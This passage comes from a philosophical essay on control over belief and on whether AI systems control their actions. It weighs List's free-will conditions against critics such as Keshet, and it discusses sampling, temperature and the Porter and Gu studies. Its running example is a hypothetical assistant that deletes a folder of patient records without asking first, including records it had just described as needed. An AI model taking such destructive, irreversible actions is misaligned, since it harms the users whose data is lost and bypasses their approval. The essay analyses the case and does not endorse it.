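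Rettler's examples of dogs and children are harder to dismiss. A dog keeps believing that a friend who often visits is a threat, and some children believe that the actor at Disneyland really is Mickey Mouse. Nobody blames them, so Rettler concludes that sensitivity to reasons isn't enough for the control that blame requires. Even appreciating reasons wouldn't be enough for someone who didn't direct their own reflections. Rettler argues that blame requires "indirect reflective control", the ability to reflect on purpose in ways that affect the belief. People can have this control without using it, just as they have some control over their weight whether or not they diet.

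This argument is about blame, and it leaves room for lesser kinds of control. Rettler describes blame as a demand that people acknowledge their mistake. A dog can't do that, but it might still have some control over what it believes. Reflection can change which evidence Nadia has in mind and how she weighs it, but she still can't choose what to believe once she has weighed it.

In *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, Kearl (2023) sets a lower standard for control, which any genuine inference meets. Tia draws 99 balls from an urn of 100, sees that they are all black, and becomes confident that the last one is black. Ham draws the same 99 balls, and then a hammer hits him on the head at just the right angle to make him confident that the last ball is black. They have the same evidence and are equally confident, but Tia's confidence comes from a conditional belief, that the last ball is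 black if the first 99 were, while Ham's comes from the hammer. Kearl regards conditional beliefs as plans for thinking, much as intentions are plans for acting, and says that Tia has "belief-level control".

This view explains why people can control beliefs without choosing them, and it gives a good reason for excluding the thermometer. Tia's conditional belief is itself sensitive to evidence, since she would give it up if she learned that whoever filled the urn always put one white ball at the bottom. Nothing that happens to a thermometer revises the link between the temperature and the reading. The example also shows that a single answer proves little, because Ham's answer is as sensible as Tia's. Only its history, or what he would have said about a different urn, reveals the difference between them.

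### When the evidence leaves a choice

Voluntarists have a better case when the evidence is less clear than Nadia's. In 1896 William James published "The Will to Believe", a reply to William Clifford, who had claimed that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought it is sometimes permissible to believe without enough evidence if there is no way of getting more. The option of believing must also be living, meaning that the person could actually come to believe it; forced, meaning that suspending judgement amounts to rejecting it; and momentous, meaning that a great deal depends on it. His main example was religious faith.

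James was writing about what people are permitted to believe, but that permission would be of little use to people who couldn't choose what to believe. Introspection doesn't settle whether they can. Aquinas held that the will can choose one side when the intellect finds neither compelling. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century friar, claimed that everyone finds from experience that they can't do this.

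Carl Ginet describes a driver who is fifty miles into a journey, isn't certain that they locked the front door, and decides to believe that they did. Odoj doubts that this is belief. The driver may only have decided to act as if the door were locked.

Blake Roeber's example is harder to explain away. Someone walking towards a road sign sees only a blur from far away, and should suspend judgement about what the sign says. From two feet away, they should believe that it says "Exit 15". Roeber argues that somewhere in between, the evidence supports believing and suspending judgement equally well, and there the walker can choose. Kurt Sylvan denies that there are such points. Roeber replies that even if Sylvan is right, the choice would be irrational, not impossible. The ability to choose seems to depend on whether the walker *thinks* both attitudes are open. Even if Roeber is right, most beliefs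 aren't like this. People also hold each other responsible for beliefs on which the evidence is clear, and a power to choose in balanced cases can't explain that.

Beliefs that make themselves true are another exception. Although Peels denies that people generally have direct control over their beliefs, he describes a cash offer that would work. A scientist who can read minds perfectly promises you $10 if, within a minute, you come to believe that you will receive $10. Andrew Reisner has a more elaborate version. A machine reads Alice's mind and displays a number that depends on the number $n$ she expects to see:

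$$f(n) = \begin{cases} n/2 + 1 & \text{if } n \geq 0 \\ n/2 - 1 & \text{if } n < 0 \end{cases}$$

The machine displays 2 if Alice expects 2, and −2 if she expects −2. Any other expectation will turn out false. If she expects 10, the machine will display 6. If she works this out and expects 6, it will display 4, and each further correction halves the distance between her expectation and 2. Alice can know that the number will be 2 or that it will be −2, and which she knows depends on which she believes. Reisner concludes only that a very limited voluntarism is true. Still, Alice's belief can aim at truth and leave her two options, so the aim of truth can't by itself rule out every choice about what to believe.

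Brian Weatherson describes a more common kind of freedom, the ability to doubt. In his example, Mark sees an orange juice carton in the fridge and believes there is juice, though he lives in a student house where people put empty cartons back. He could have stopped to consider that the carton might be empty, and he blames himself for not doing so. On this view, people control many of their beliefs by controlling which possibilities they take seriously. Someone who thinks belief is involuntary can call this indirect control, since Mark would have changed his belief by doing something else first.

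Odoj develops a related idea into a theory of doxastic freedom, illustrated by four people who respond to reports in several leading media outlets that chicken meat is dangerous for small children. Andrew wants more serious evidence because his autistic child eats only pasta with chicken, so a mistake would have serious consequences. Gregory does too, but only because he hates cooking and chicken is quick. Christopher has no stake in the matter and believes the reports. Thomas also believes them, but he is a vegetarian who would be glad to stop preparing meat.

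All four fathers have the same evidence. No rule sets how much evidence is enough, so each of them has to balance gaining true beliefs against avoiding false ones. Odoj calls this balance a "doxastic strategy". Practical circumstances may affect it as long as the person cares about the truth, as Andrew and Christopher do. Gregory and Thomas set their standards to reach the belief they prefer, which Odoj calls "doxastic self-deception".

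Gregory can't do this knowingly, because he has to hide his motive from himself. Odoj therefore accepts that self-deception alone isn't conscious control. She locates the control in metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking. Gregory could have noticed why he was being so demanding and adjusted his standard. Odoj can therefore say that people could, in a sense, have believed otherwise, which doxastic compatibilists do without, and she doesn't have to claim that people can believe whatever they like. But her criterion is hard for an observer to apply, because Andrew and Gregory have heard the same reports and ask for the same thing, and differ only in their motives.

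These views disagree even about Nadia, who read a clear log and believed what it showed.

| View | What control over a belief requires | Does Nadia control hers? |
|---|---|---|
| Alston | Producing a particular belief by deciding to, or by other means that usually work | No |
| Steup and Ryan | The belief comes from a process that responds to epistemic reasons | Yes |
| McHugh and McCormick | The process responds to epistemic reasons and is the believer's own | Yes |
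| Hieronymi, evaluative control | The believer settles for herself whether the claim is true | Yes |
| Kearl | The belief comes from a conditional belief that is itself sensitive to evidence | Yes, if she inferred it from the date |
| Peels | Control over things that influence the belief | Only if she could have done something that would have changed it |
| Rettler | The ability to reflect on purpose in ways that affect the belief | Yes, if reflection could change it |
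| Ginet and Roeber | More than one attitude seems open on the evidence, and the believer chooses | No |
| Odoj | The ability to notice and correct bias in how much evidence one asks for | Yes, if she has that ability |

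## The case that AI systems control what they do

In Nadia's case, the only doubt was whether she controlled the belief behind the deletion. With a language model, we can also doubt whether it controls the deletion itself. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) sets out what it would take for an AI system to control such an act, and argues that such control is much less far-fetched than it sounds.

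Christian List, a philosopher and decision theorist in Munich, means something modest by free will. He doesn't ask for the power to break the laws of nature, or for control over everything that formed one's character, since people have neither. He wants the capacity that a judge looks for when distinguishing a planned crime from harm done while sleepwalking. An entity has it, on his account, if and only if it meets three conditions:

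- Intentional agency: it pursues goals, guided by states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there is more than one course of action it could take.
- Causal control: those states are the "difference-making causes" of what it does.

The second condition separates List from Fischer and Ravizza, whose driver guides the car even though it could only have turned right. List prefers to say that free agents always have alternatives. Martin Luther, when told to renounce his criticism of the Church, supposedly said that he could do no other. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett took Luther's refusal as a free act by someone who couldn't have acted otherwise. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

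### Explaining the assistant

List borrows his method, the "intentional stance", from Dennett. It means treating a system as having beliefs and desires and seeing how well that predicts its behaviour. Suppose the assistant reads the backup log, deletes the folder, finds the disk still nearly full and empties the recycle bin. "It wants to free up space and thinks the folder has a backup" explains all of this in one sentence. The weights and the context explain it too, but only through an enormous number of multiplications.

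For Dennett, anything that the intentional stance predicts well enough is an agent by definition. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer, so he treats a good intentional explanation as evidence of agency instead. Physicists similarly believe in gravity because it explains so much, but gravity is not the same thing as its explanatory success. If somebody later found a better explanation of the assistant, the assistant might stop being an agent under Dennett's definition without changing in any way, while on List's view only the evidence for its agency would have changed.

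His argument about AI then runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer system could have beliefs, and also desires, which represent how things are to be. Whether language models have them is largely an empirical matter, but a system trained only to predict text could acquire them as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction.
2. An intentional explanation assumes that the agent has several options, evaluates them in the light of its goals, and picks one on that basis. Anyone who explains the deletion this way therefore assumes that the assistant could have left the folder alone, just as economists assume that shoppers could have bought something else.
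3. If the assistant's goals or beliefs made the difference to what it did, it also had causal control.
4. So if the best explanation of a system has all these features, we have good reason to think that the system has free will.

List argues that an AI system can be an agent even if, as critics may say, there is only an algorithm underneath. He cites Dennett's observation that a person is an assembly of trillions of cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts ruled out agency in the whole, people wouldn't be agents either. And a low-level description doesn't make a high-level one false. An engineer can describe a computer as current flowing through chips, but writing software also requires describing it as running programs. List makes a similar case for corporations, whose behavior economists routinely explain as choosing among options to increase profit.

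He also thinks the demand for explainable AI gives developers a reason to build systems that fit this pattern. A user who asks why the folder is gone usually wants to know why the assistant deleted it *instead of* asking first, and an explanation in terms of goals and options suits that question.

### What made the difference to the folder

Causal control is the condition that bears most directly on the deletion. For a state to be the difference-making cause of an act, two counterfactuals must be true:

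1. If the agent had not been in that state, it would not have performed the act.
2. If the agent had been in that state in other, similar circumstances, it would also have performed the act.

List's example is a committee member who raises an arm because they intend to vote yes. In the folder case, suppose the assistant deletes the folder while in a state that represents it as backed up. An experimenter would test the first counterfactual by removing that state, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the assistant still deletes the folder. They would test the second by keeping the state and varying things that shouldn't matter, like the folder's name. If the assistant deletes whatever it is told to delete, with or without a backup, the first counterfactual is false and the belief made no difference to the deletion. If it deletes only when the user says "please", the second is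 false.

The counterfactuals also explain why List doesn't name the whole computation as the cause. The exact micro-state behind the deletion includes every number the computer calculated along the way. If one of those numbers had been different in the last decimal place, the assistant would usually have deleted the folder anyway, so that exact micro-state is too specific to be what made the difference.

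A simple experiment is to tell the assistant that the backup failed. This changes the text in the context and perhaps also the assistant's belief, so one refusal doesn't show which change caused it. The experimenter could give the same news in ten wordings, and then in Finnish. If the assistant refuses every time, the information explains the refusals better than any particular string of tokens does.

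A system can have causal control over an act without being responsive to reasons. The system that recognised nine reasons against deleting the folder, and deleted it every time, failed all three of the standards that Fischer and Ravizza considered. But suppose its goal was simply to carry out requests. Without that goal it would have left the folder alone, and with it the system deletes the folder in every variant, so both counterfactuals are true. List can therefore credit it with causal control over deleting patient records that it had just described as needed. His condition requires only that the agent's own states produce the act, so a single-minded system can easily meet it even if those states aren't sensitive to anything worth caring about.

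The accounts can also disagree in the other direction. In the Frankfurt-style version of the folder case, a hidden rule would have replaced any refusal with the delete command. Fischer and Ravizza can still say that the model guided the deletion. On List's account, the answer depends on whether the hidden rule is part of the system. If it is, the system would have deleted the folder whatever the model represented, and the first counterfactual is false. If the system is the model alone, a deletion forced by the rule wouldn't have been the model's act, so the counterfactual can be true. List says that free will belongs to the whole AI system and not to the computer that runs it, but this doesn't settle whether a rule in the surrounding software is part of that system.

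### Two computations and one belief

Suppose the program always takes the most probable token, so nothing is random. The weights and the context then completely determine the command. How could the assistant have left the folder alone?

List answers that "could" means something different at each level of description. For example, an assistant might have the same goal and belief in two runs, wanting to free up space and thinking that the folder is probably backed up. This goal and belief make up macro-state $M$. The two contexts differ only by a stray space in the user's message, which shifts the probabilities slightly. For simplicity, this example treats each act as a single token.

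| Level | State now | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | $s_1$: delete 51%, ask first 49% | Deletes |
| Computation | $s_2$: delete 49%, ask first 51% | Asks first |
| Goals and beliefs | $M$, which $s_1$ and $s_2$ both realise | Deletes or asks first |

Let $f$ take each micro-state to the one that follows it, and let $m$ take each micro-state to the macro-state it realises. Suppose the micro-states $s_1$ and $s_2$ realise the same macro-state, $m(s_1) = m(s_2) = M$, but their successors realise different ones, $m(f(s_1)) \neq m(f(s_2))$. Each state of the computation then has only one successor, but $M$ has two possible successors at the level of goals and beliefs. List gives a larger model of the same kind in The Brains Blog's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* and concludes that it makes no sense to call a system deterministic without saying at which level.

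The mathematics is right, but Cyr and Gilley (2025) argue in *No Easy Compatibilism* that this openness only reflects an incomplete description. They imagine a video game in which either of two strings of code can produce the same game state, but each leads to a different next state. A player who sees only the screen thinks both continuations are possible, but a player who found out which string was running would realise that only one ever was. Jesús Zamora, a reader of the blog post, objected similarly that two exact copies of a system would always do the same thing. People can test this with a language model by making exact copies and comparing what they do.

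List replies that this only repeats that the lower level is deterministic, which he never denied. In an interview with List, the physicist Sean Carroll said that the world is indeterministic at the level of people flipping coins, because he doesn't know how a coin will land. List basically agreed, but objected to putting it in terms of what people know, because that makes the openness sound like mere ignorance. He told Carroll that if only what appears at the most fundamental level were real, solid surfaces, universities and unemployment wouldn't be real.

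That is a good defence of the reality of goals and beliefs, but a weaker one of the openness, because $M$ can be real and still leave out whatever determines which of the two acts occurs. Here a stray space determines it, and nobody would say that the assistant controlled whether it asked first. The branching even seems to work against the third condition, since under the second counterfactual the same state leads to the same act in similar circumstances, and here it doesn't.

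List could put the branch earlier, so that $M$ leaves open which intention the assistant will form, and the intention then makes the difference. He also insists that openness isn't randomness, because an agent *could* choose any of its options and its reasons explain which one it *will* choose. For example, List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, yet he says the choice is up to him. But his model then implies that some physical state realising exactly the same agential state, including his dislike of alcohol, would have led him to order wine. It is hard to see why that possibility would give him more control over his order. List accepts that openness isn't enough by itself, and Sekatskaya makes the same point in her review of a paper by Ville Kokko.

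Other critics dispute different parts of List's argument. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, argues that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of agency, using a probabilistic model built on assumptions List is committed to. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts List's claim that an agent can have several options at the level of agency even if the physical level is deterministic, but doubts that the options decision theorists need to explain behaviour are the ones that matter for blame.

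The case for AI control can be made without the second condition. If Fischer is right that the driver of the faulty car steers it, an assistant whose goals and beliefs made the difference to a deletion may have controlled the deletion even if its computations left no alternative open. List would call this a watered-down free will, but it loses very little as an account of control.

### Thermostats and chess programs

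If a good intentional explanation is evidence of free will, then there seems to be evidence that even thermostats have it, which is a problem for this view. We can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold, "desires" 20 degrees and "chooses" to turn on the heating. This kind of explanation fits a chess program even better, since the program goes through the legal moves, evaluates each one and picks the best.

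List does not credit the thermostat or the chess program with choices. He says we should credit a system with choices only if that explains its behavior clearly better than an account without them. An engineer can explain the thermostat as a mechanical device, and a fixed rule that takes each chess position to the next describes the chess program without reference to goals. But often nobody can explain what people do except as choices. List says the same holds for an AI system if it is so complex that other explanations are "practically infeasible".

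List's exclusion works for the thermostat but is less secure for the chess program. A language model also has a fixed rule, since its weights map every context to a set of probabilities. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, holds that such a mapping fully characterises these models. So the exclusion has to depend on whether anyone can use the rule to explain what the system does, not on whether a rule exists. Nobody can do that for a strong chess program without running it. "It wanted to open a line to the king" is a more informative explanation of why the program gave up a rook. List partly concedes this in a footnote, where he notes that if the rule has to mention the program's scoring function, the language of choice may not really have gone away. He also allows that free will comes in degrees, so he could say the chess program has only a little.

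A harder problem is that "practically infeasible" depends on the tools people have. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the computations inside a model do. If in a few years they could trace any deletion through those computations in an afternoon, List could still say that the assistant had free will, because he treats the feasibility of a low-level explanation only as evidence. But then a workable low-level explanation wouldn't show that the chess program lacks agency either.

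What researchers find with the tools seems to matter more than whether the tools work. They might find a state that tracks whether the folder has a backup, and see the deletion stop when they change it. The low-level explanation would then contain the belief, and List's case would be stronger. Or they might find separate habits, one for the word "delete" and another for polite requests, with nothing that represents backups. In that case, the intentional explanation was a convenient summary. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues along these lines that anyone judging whether a system is an agent has to look at its architecture as well as its behaviour. List's method leans heavily on behaviour, although his condition of causal control already concerns what happens inside the system.

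Interpretability could also threaten List's position because he concedes in the blog post that free will is incompatible with determinism at the level of agency itself. If researchers could describe a model's goals and beliefs in enough detail to predict every act from them, the model would fail his second condition because its psychology was too well understood. That would be a strange reason to deny that the model controls what it does, which is another reason to drop the condition.

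### Agents that may already qualify

List doesn't say whether any current system has free will. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, applies List's three conditions to two agents that run on language models. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik is an assassin drone that Martela made up. He argues that both meet the conditions, because the best and "only viable" way to explain either of them is to say that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that he thinks the result applies broadly to the language-model agents now available.

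The drone can't be evidence about existing systems, because Martela decides how it behaves. Voyager is a better case. Agents of this type combine a language model with separate units for memory, planning and execution, so some of their goals may exist as written plans. Editing such a plan would test the first counterfactual directly. If someone replaced the goal of finding iron with the goal of building a shelter and the digging stopped, that would show that the plan affects what the agent does. This is a more convincing argument than the claim that no other explanation is viable, which is a strong claim about software whose parts engineers designed to do particular jobs.

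Martela says these agents have "functional" free will, as opposed to "physical" free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List rejects this contrast because he thinks free will exists only at the level of agency, for both people and machines. In his view, calling it "functional" wrongly makes it sound like a lesser kind of free will.

Some philosophers think AI systems are too passive to act on their own. Sven Nyholm has argued that people start, supervise and manage what such machines do, so the agency belongs to people and machines working together. Christian List answers that an assistant waiting for a request is like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant rather than absent. He claims free will for the system only while it is choosing.

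In *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), Morgan Porter tried to test models directly, using a definition of free will that includes responsiveness to reasons. Porter gave two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic a dilemma about a self-driving car that must kill either two pedestrians or its one passenger. The models had to score each option from −100 to +100 and choose one. All four sacrificed the passenger. When Porter told them that the passenger was their mother, all four sacrificed the pedestrians. Porter then added pedestrians until each model switched back, which took between 3 and 20 of them. When the scenario included friends pleading and passing judgement, it took between 5 and 500.

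The answers clearly vary with the story, but it's much less clear that they vary with reasons. Porter didn't try changes that give no reason, like the colour of the car, so we can't tell a model that weighs reasons from one that reacts to any new detail. Friends' disapproval moved one model's threshold from 20 deaths to 500, which looks more like giving in to pressure than weighing reasons. All four models found inconsistencies in their earlier answers, which Porter also counts as evidence of self-correction, but the prompt had told them to look for some.

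The data also have problems. Option A kills the passenger in the description of the method but the pedestrians in the results. Several scores are below −100, the bottom of the scale, and in one case a model scored both options at −100 and chose anyway. Porter acknowledges that the scenarios and models were few. The models also only said what they would do, so the system that names nine reasons and deletes the folder every time would do well on a test like this.

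### Questioning the goal itself

In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Tayyebe Gholami and Hassan Hosseini-Sarvari argue that List describes something real but misnames it. They distinguish functional autonomy, robust free will and moral responsibility, and argue that List's conditions conflate the first two. On their account, an agent with robust free will must be able to revise its ultimate ends in light of what it values. The assistant might drop its plan to delete the folder after seeing that the backup failed, because keeping the folder is a better way of helping the user. To have robust free will, it would also have to be able to ask whether helping the user is worth doing, and to stop if it decided that it wasn't.

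Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari hold that this power presupposes conscious experience and attitudes like resentment and gratitude, so no current AI system has it. They also warn of "algorithmic responsibility evasion", in which a company blames its system's free choice for the harm the system did.

List has a reply to the warning. He treats free will as a descriptive notion, which he thinks great apes probably satisfy, and says moral responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought. Even if a company proved that its assistant had deleted the folder freely, in List's sense, it would not have shown that the assistant was to blame, let alone that the company was blameless. The warning applies more to Martela's position, since his university's announcement says moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent.

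Control over a single act also doesn't seem to require the power to revise one's ultimate ends. A father who could never bring himself to question whether his children matter still controls whether he packs their lunch. The requirement is more plausible for responsibility, especially responsibility for being the kind of agent one is, and List can accept it there without changing his three conditions. He similarly leaves consciousness out of them because they describe what a system can do, and he thinks a being with no experiences could in principle meet all three.

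But List's critics can use his reading of Luther against him. He says that Luther had a real alternative because he could have recanted by abandoning his values. By that standard, a choice between two ways of serving a fixed goal isn't enough. The assistant would have to be able to act against the goal, which is close to what Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari require.

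## The case that AI systems only generate outputs

Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari accept that an AI system can pursue a goal, and deny only that it can question the goal. Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, accepts much less. On his view, when an assistant deletes a folder, a model has computed some probabilities and a program has picked from them, and nobody has chosen anything. He is mainly interested in moral responsibility, and argues roughly as follows:

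1. Only an agent that can undertake commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Undertaking commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's acts as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have neither the intentionality nor the capacity.
5. So they aren't morally responsible for anything.

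Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something. Nadia's belief is about the backup, and a thermometer's reading is about the temperature. Her belief has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to her, while the reading has only derived intentionality because its meaning comes from the people who made and use the thermometer. Keshet says that a thermometer showing 22°C in a freezing room is malfunctioning, whereas Nadia would be mistaken if her belief were false.

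His example of a commitment is a promise. Someone who makes one understands that it binds them, can tell later whether they kept it, and can acknowledge or disown it. A person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure has expressed no commitment, so we don't blame them as we would blame a liar.

Many cases fall between telling a lie and having a seizure. A dog that waits for its owner to leave the kitchen before taking a sandwich controls what it does, though it has made no commitment. A fifteen-year-old who signs a contract may not be bound by it but still controls the act of signing. So even if the first two steps of the argument are true and models lack commitments, it doesn't follow that they lack control. Only the claim that nothing in a model is about anything for the model counts against control, because if that were true, the model would have no goals or beliefs to act on.

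### What it takes to make a commitment

When an AI system says "This folder is safe to delete," it seems to make a modest commitment. *The Polite Liar* (2025) points out that asserting something means presenting oneself as in a position to know it. But a model without access to a calendar can still assert that the meeting is at 3 PM.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that people keep score of what each speaker has claimed and must now defend. On this view, a commitment is a standing that people give each other, so inspecting a model couldn't show whether it has one. *Asymmetric Communication* concludes that a model can't have this standing, because people keep score of its outputs but it doesn't keep score of theirs. This conclusion agrees with Keshet's, but it rests on a human practice and is little help in determining who or what controlled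 the deletion.

A more practical obstacle is that some agents have no means of doing what they promise. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines whether an agent has the tools to carry out a promise, and whether it can act after its turn ends, schedule things, keep memories between sessions and create obligations for third parties. Engineers can supply most of these abilities without changing the model's weights. Keshet also requires an assistant to understand itself as bound by its promises, and on his view even one that always kept its word would lack that understanding.

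His evidence is that a model may state in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another justify breaking them, "without any capacity to reconcile these outputs". Models do contradict themselves, but he doesn't report an experiment testing whether they can reconcile the contradictions. Such an experiment could put both statements in the same context and check whether the model withdraws either. Researchers can also test whether models recognise their own outputs, and they can't predict the results from the design of the transformer.

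### Meaningful to whom?

In an appendix, Keshet replies to functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, whether in a brain or a computer. He argues that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to the system. But functionalists also care about how internal states cause one another, so he is mostly answering a cruder view. He replies similarly to Dennett's intentional stance, saying that we can treat a system as if it had beliefs without those beliefs meaning anything to it. Both replies assume that models have only derived intentionality, which is what his opponents dispute.

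Keshet's independent support for that claim comes from two older arguments. John Searle argued in 1980 that following formal rules for handling symbols is not enough to understand them. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols never acquire a meaning of their own. Harnad's argument is strongest against a model that has only dealt with text. Keshet extends it to models that also take in images and sound by pointing out that these models often describe things that aren't there. But such errors show that their perception is unreliable, not that it is about nothing.

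The argument is even weaker against an assistant that lists the files in a folder, deletes them and gets an error message back. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) agrees with Keshet, arguing that words need the right intentions behind them. It also discusses a rival causal view, on which a model's word refers to the main source of the information the model associates with that word. On that view, the assistant's phrase "this folder" refers to the folder whose files it listed.

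A model's words may be meaningful without meeting Keshet's requirements. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod applies a theory by Ruth Millikan to language models. On this theory, a model's words are about the world if the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The overview adds that this leaves open whether the model does so intentionally, so meeting this condition doesn't mean the model has a mind.

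*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both brains and machines. It identifies intentionality with having a finite structure that produces correct answers over a whole domain, and current models have such a structure. This won't persuade anyone who thinks intentionality isn't a matter of correct answers. But Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical. If it is, some physical difference separates Nadia from the assistant, and he doesn't say which difference would be enough. His argument depends mostly on the distinction between original and derived intentionality, but he gives no way to check which kind a system has.

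### What settles a draw

The title of Keshet's paper is about sampling, where the arithmetic is simple. A model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities at temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the backup has failed, and the assistant's scores are 2 for "refuse" and 0 for "comply", with each option a single token. At temperature 1 the chance of refusing is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. At temperature 0.5 it is $e^4/(e^4+1)$, or about 0.98. Changing the temperature setting changes the chance of refusing even though the scores stay the same.

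*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how a program then draws a token. The program gives each token a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as the token's probability, generates a number in that interval, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. At temperature 1, any number below 0.88 leads to a refusal and any higher number leads to the folder being deleted. The numbers usually come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a "seed", so the same seed gives the same draw if everything else is the same.

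If the random number drawn during sampling is 0.93, the model deletes the folder. The model's scores and the chosen temperature set the odds of deletion, but the random number, which has nothing to do with backups, explains why this run ended in a deletion when most would not.

Models also have little control over the probabilities of their outputs. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Google's Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. An attacker who knew the odds should then succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate requests, the models inspected one server so rarely that such an attacker would have succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Gu and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", since strong models can state that uniform inspection is best. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the models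 were receptive to the reason for inspecting uniformly but reacted to it poorly. People are also bad at being random, so the result shows that the models' control is limited but doesn't prove that they have none.

### Does chance take control away?

Libertarians about free will, who think free acts can't be determined in advance, have long faced a version of this problem. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, illustrates it with Clara, who has to decide whether to turn a key and accept a bet. Her decision is undetermined, with even odds. Shabo follows an argument by Peter van Inwagen and imagines rolling the world back to just before she decides and letting it run again, several hundred times. She turns the key in about half the replays, though nothing before the decision differs. Her decision starts to seem no more up to her than which of two lamps lights up on a randomising machine.

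Nobody can return Clara to an earlier state, but anyone with a model's weights can rerun it with the same context and new random seeds. In 1,000 runs at temperature 1, the assistant would refuse about 880 times.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* distinguishes the objection that chance adds no control an agent couldn't have had without it from the luck objection, which is that chance takes control away. Keshet asserts the first when he writes that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He is surely right about token sampling, and List, who insists that openness isn't randomness, could agree. But it doesn't follow that a system that samples has no control, or even much less than it would have without sampling.

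Suppose that, in the example, a good backup would reverse the scores to 0 for "refuse" and 2 for "comply". At temperature 1, a random draw below 0.12 then produces a refusal whether or not the backup worked, and a draw above 0.88 leads to the folder being deleted either way. For the 76% of draws in between, the output depends on whether the backup worked.

| Temperature | Refuses if the backup failed | Refuses if it worked | Draws in which the backup decides |
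|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 46% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 96% |
| Always take the top token | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last column relies on the assumption that the number would have been the same with a different backup. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2026) objects to an existing method for working out what a model would have said to another prompt, because the method assumes that one can change how the sampling works without changing the model. Someone who agrees might prefer to compare only the two middle percentages, which also show that the backup matters, though less as the temperature rises.

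So chance removes some control here, but not all of it. The libertarian Robert Kane describes a man who hits a glass tabletop to shatter it. Even if it is undetermined whether the glass will break, he may well be responsible if it does. A refusal seems similar when the scores made it the most likely output. The 12% of samples that lead to a deletion look more like slips. If a user makes the same request ten times at temperature 1, the chance of at least one deletion is $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or about 72%.

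It may also matter where chance enters the process. Alfred Mele has described a view on which chance affects only which considerations come to mind, and the agent's judgement then determines the decision. Models that write out their reasoning before answering might fit that description, if the answer is nearly settled by the time they give it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked a small model questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. On average, the model's eventual answer had reached a probability of 88% by 17 to 31 tokens before it appeared, depending on the type of question, and it remained the most probable answer from then on. They always took the most probable token, though, so this doesn't show what happens under sampling, and changing the preference inside the model didn't reliably change the answer. They call the settled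 preference "commitment", but it involves none of the understanding that Keshet means by the word.

When the program always takes the top token, the luck objection no longer applies. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the output can still vary in practice, because servers process requests in batches and slight rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens comes out on top. Keshet reaches the same verdict either way, since he counts taking the top token as another sampling strategy. But if his verdict is the same with and without chance, it doesn't depend on chance, and it is more useful to ask what the scores depend on.

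### Probabilities and reasons

Keshet says that his account is compatible with Fischer and Ravizza's, but that models fail their test because "statistical correlations" rather than reasons govern what models do. The test is about what the same mechanism would do if the reasons were different. An assistant that refuses 88% of the time after a failed backup and 12% of the time after a successful one does rather well on it, even though every step of that process is statistical.

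Hydari and Iqbal mention that the softmax formula has the same form as a standard economic model of how people choose between options, such as taking the bus or driving. A commuter with a 70% chance of taking the bus can still have a reason to take it, and the probability can depend on that reason. List would say that the probability and the reason belong to different levels of description, but the point doesn't depend on his theory of levels.

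The formula would look the same if the scores depended on the word "please" and not on the backup. A description in terms of probabilities therefore can't show whether a model responds to reasons. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position that fits this well. It denies that models have unified beliefs or intentions as people do, but would keep those words for carefully specified functional roles.

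*Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) raises a different worry, that random variation makes it hard to find the stable traits that would be evidence of a coherent agent. An observer can learn little from a single run, but a steady rate of 88% over many runs is itself a stable trait, and an experimenter can measure it more precisely than most people's habits.

### Learning from its own outputs

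Keshet also argues from how models are trained. He says that developers train a model to predict the next token of human text, always from the real preceding words and never from its own output, and that sampling plays no part until the model is in use. He concludes that the model learns the statistics of language.

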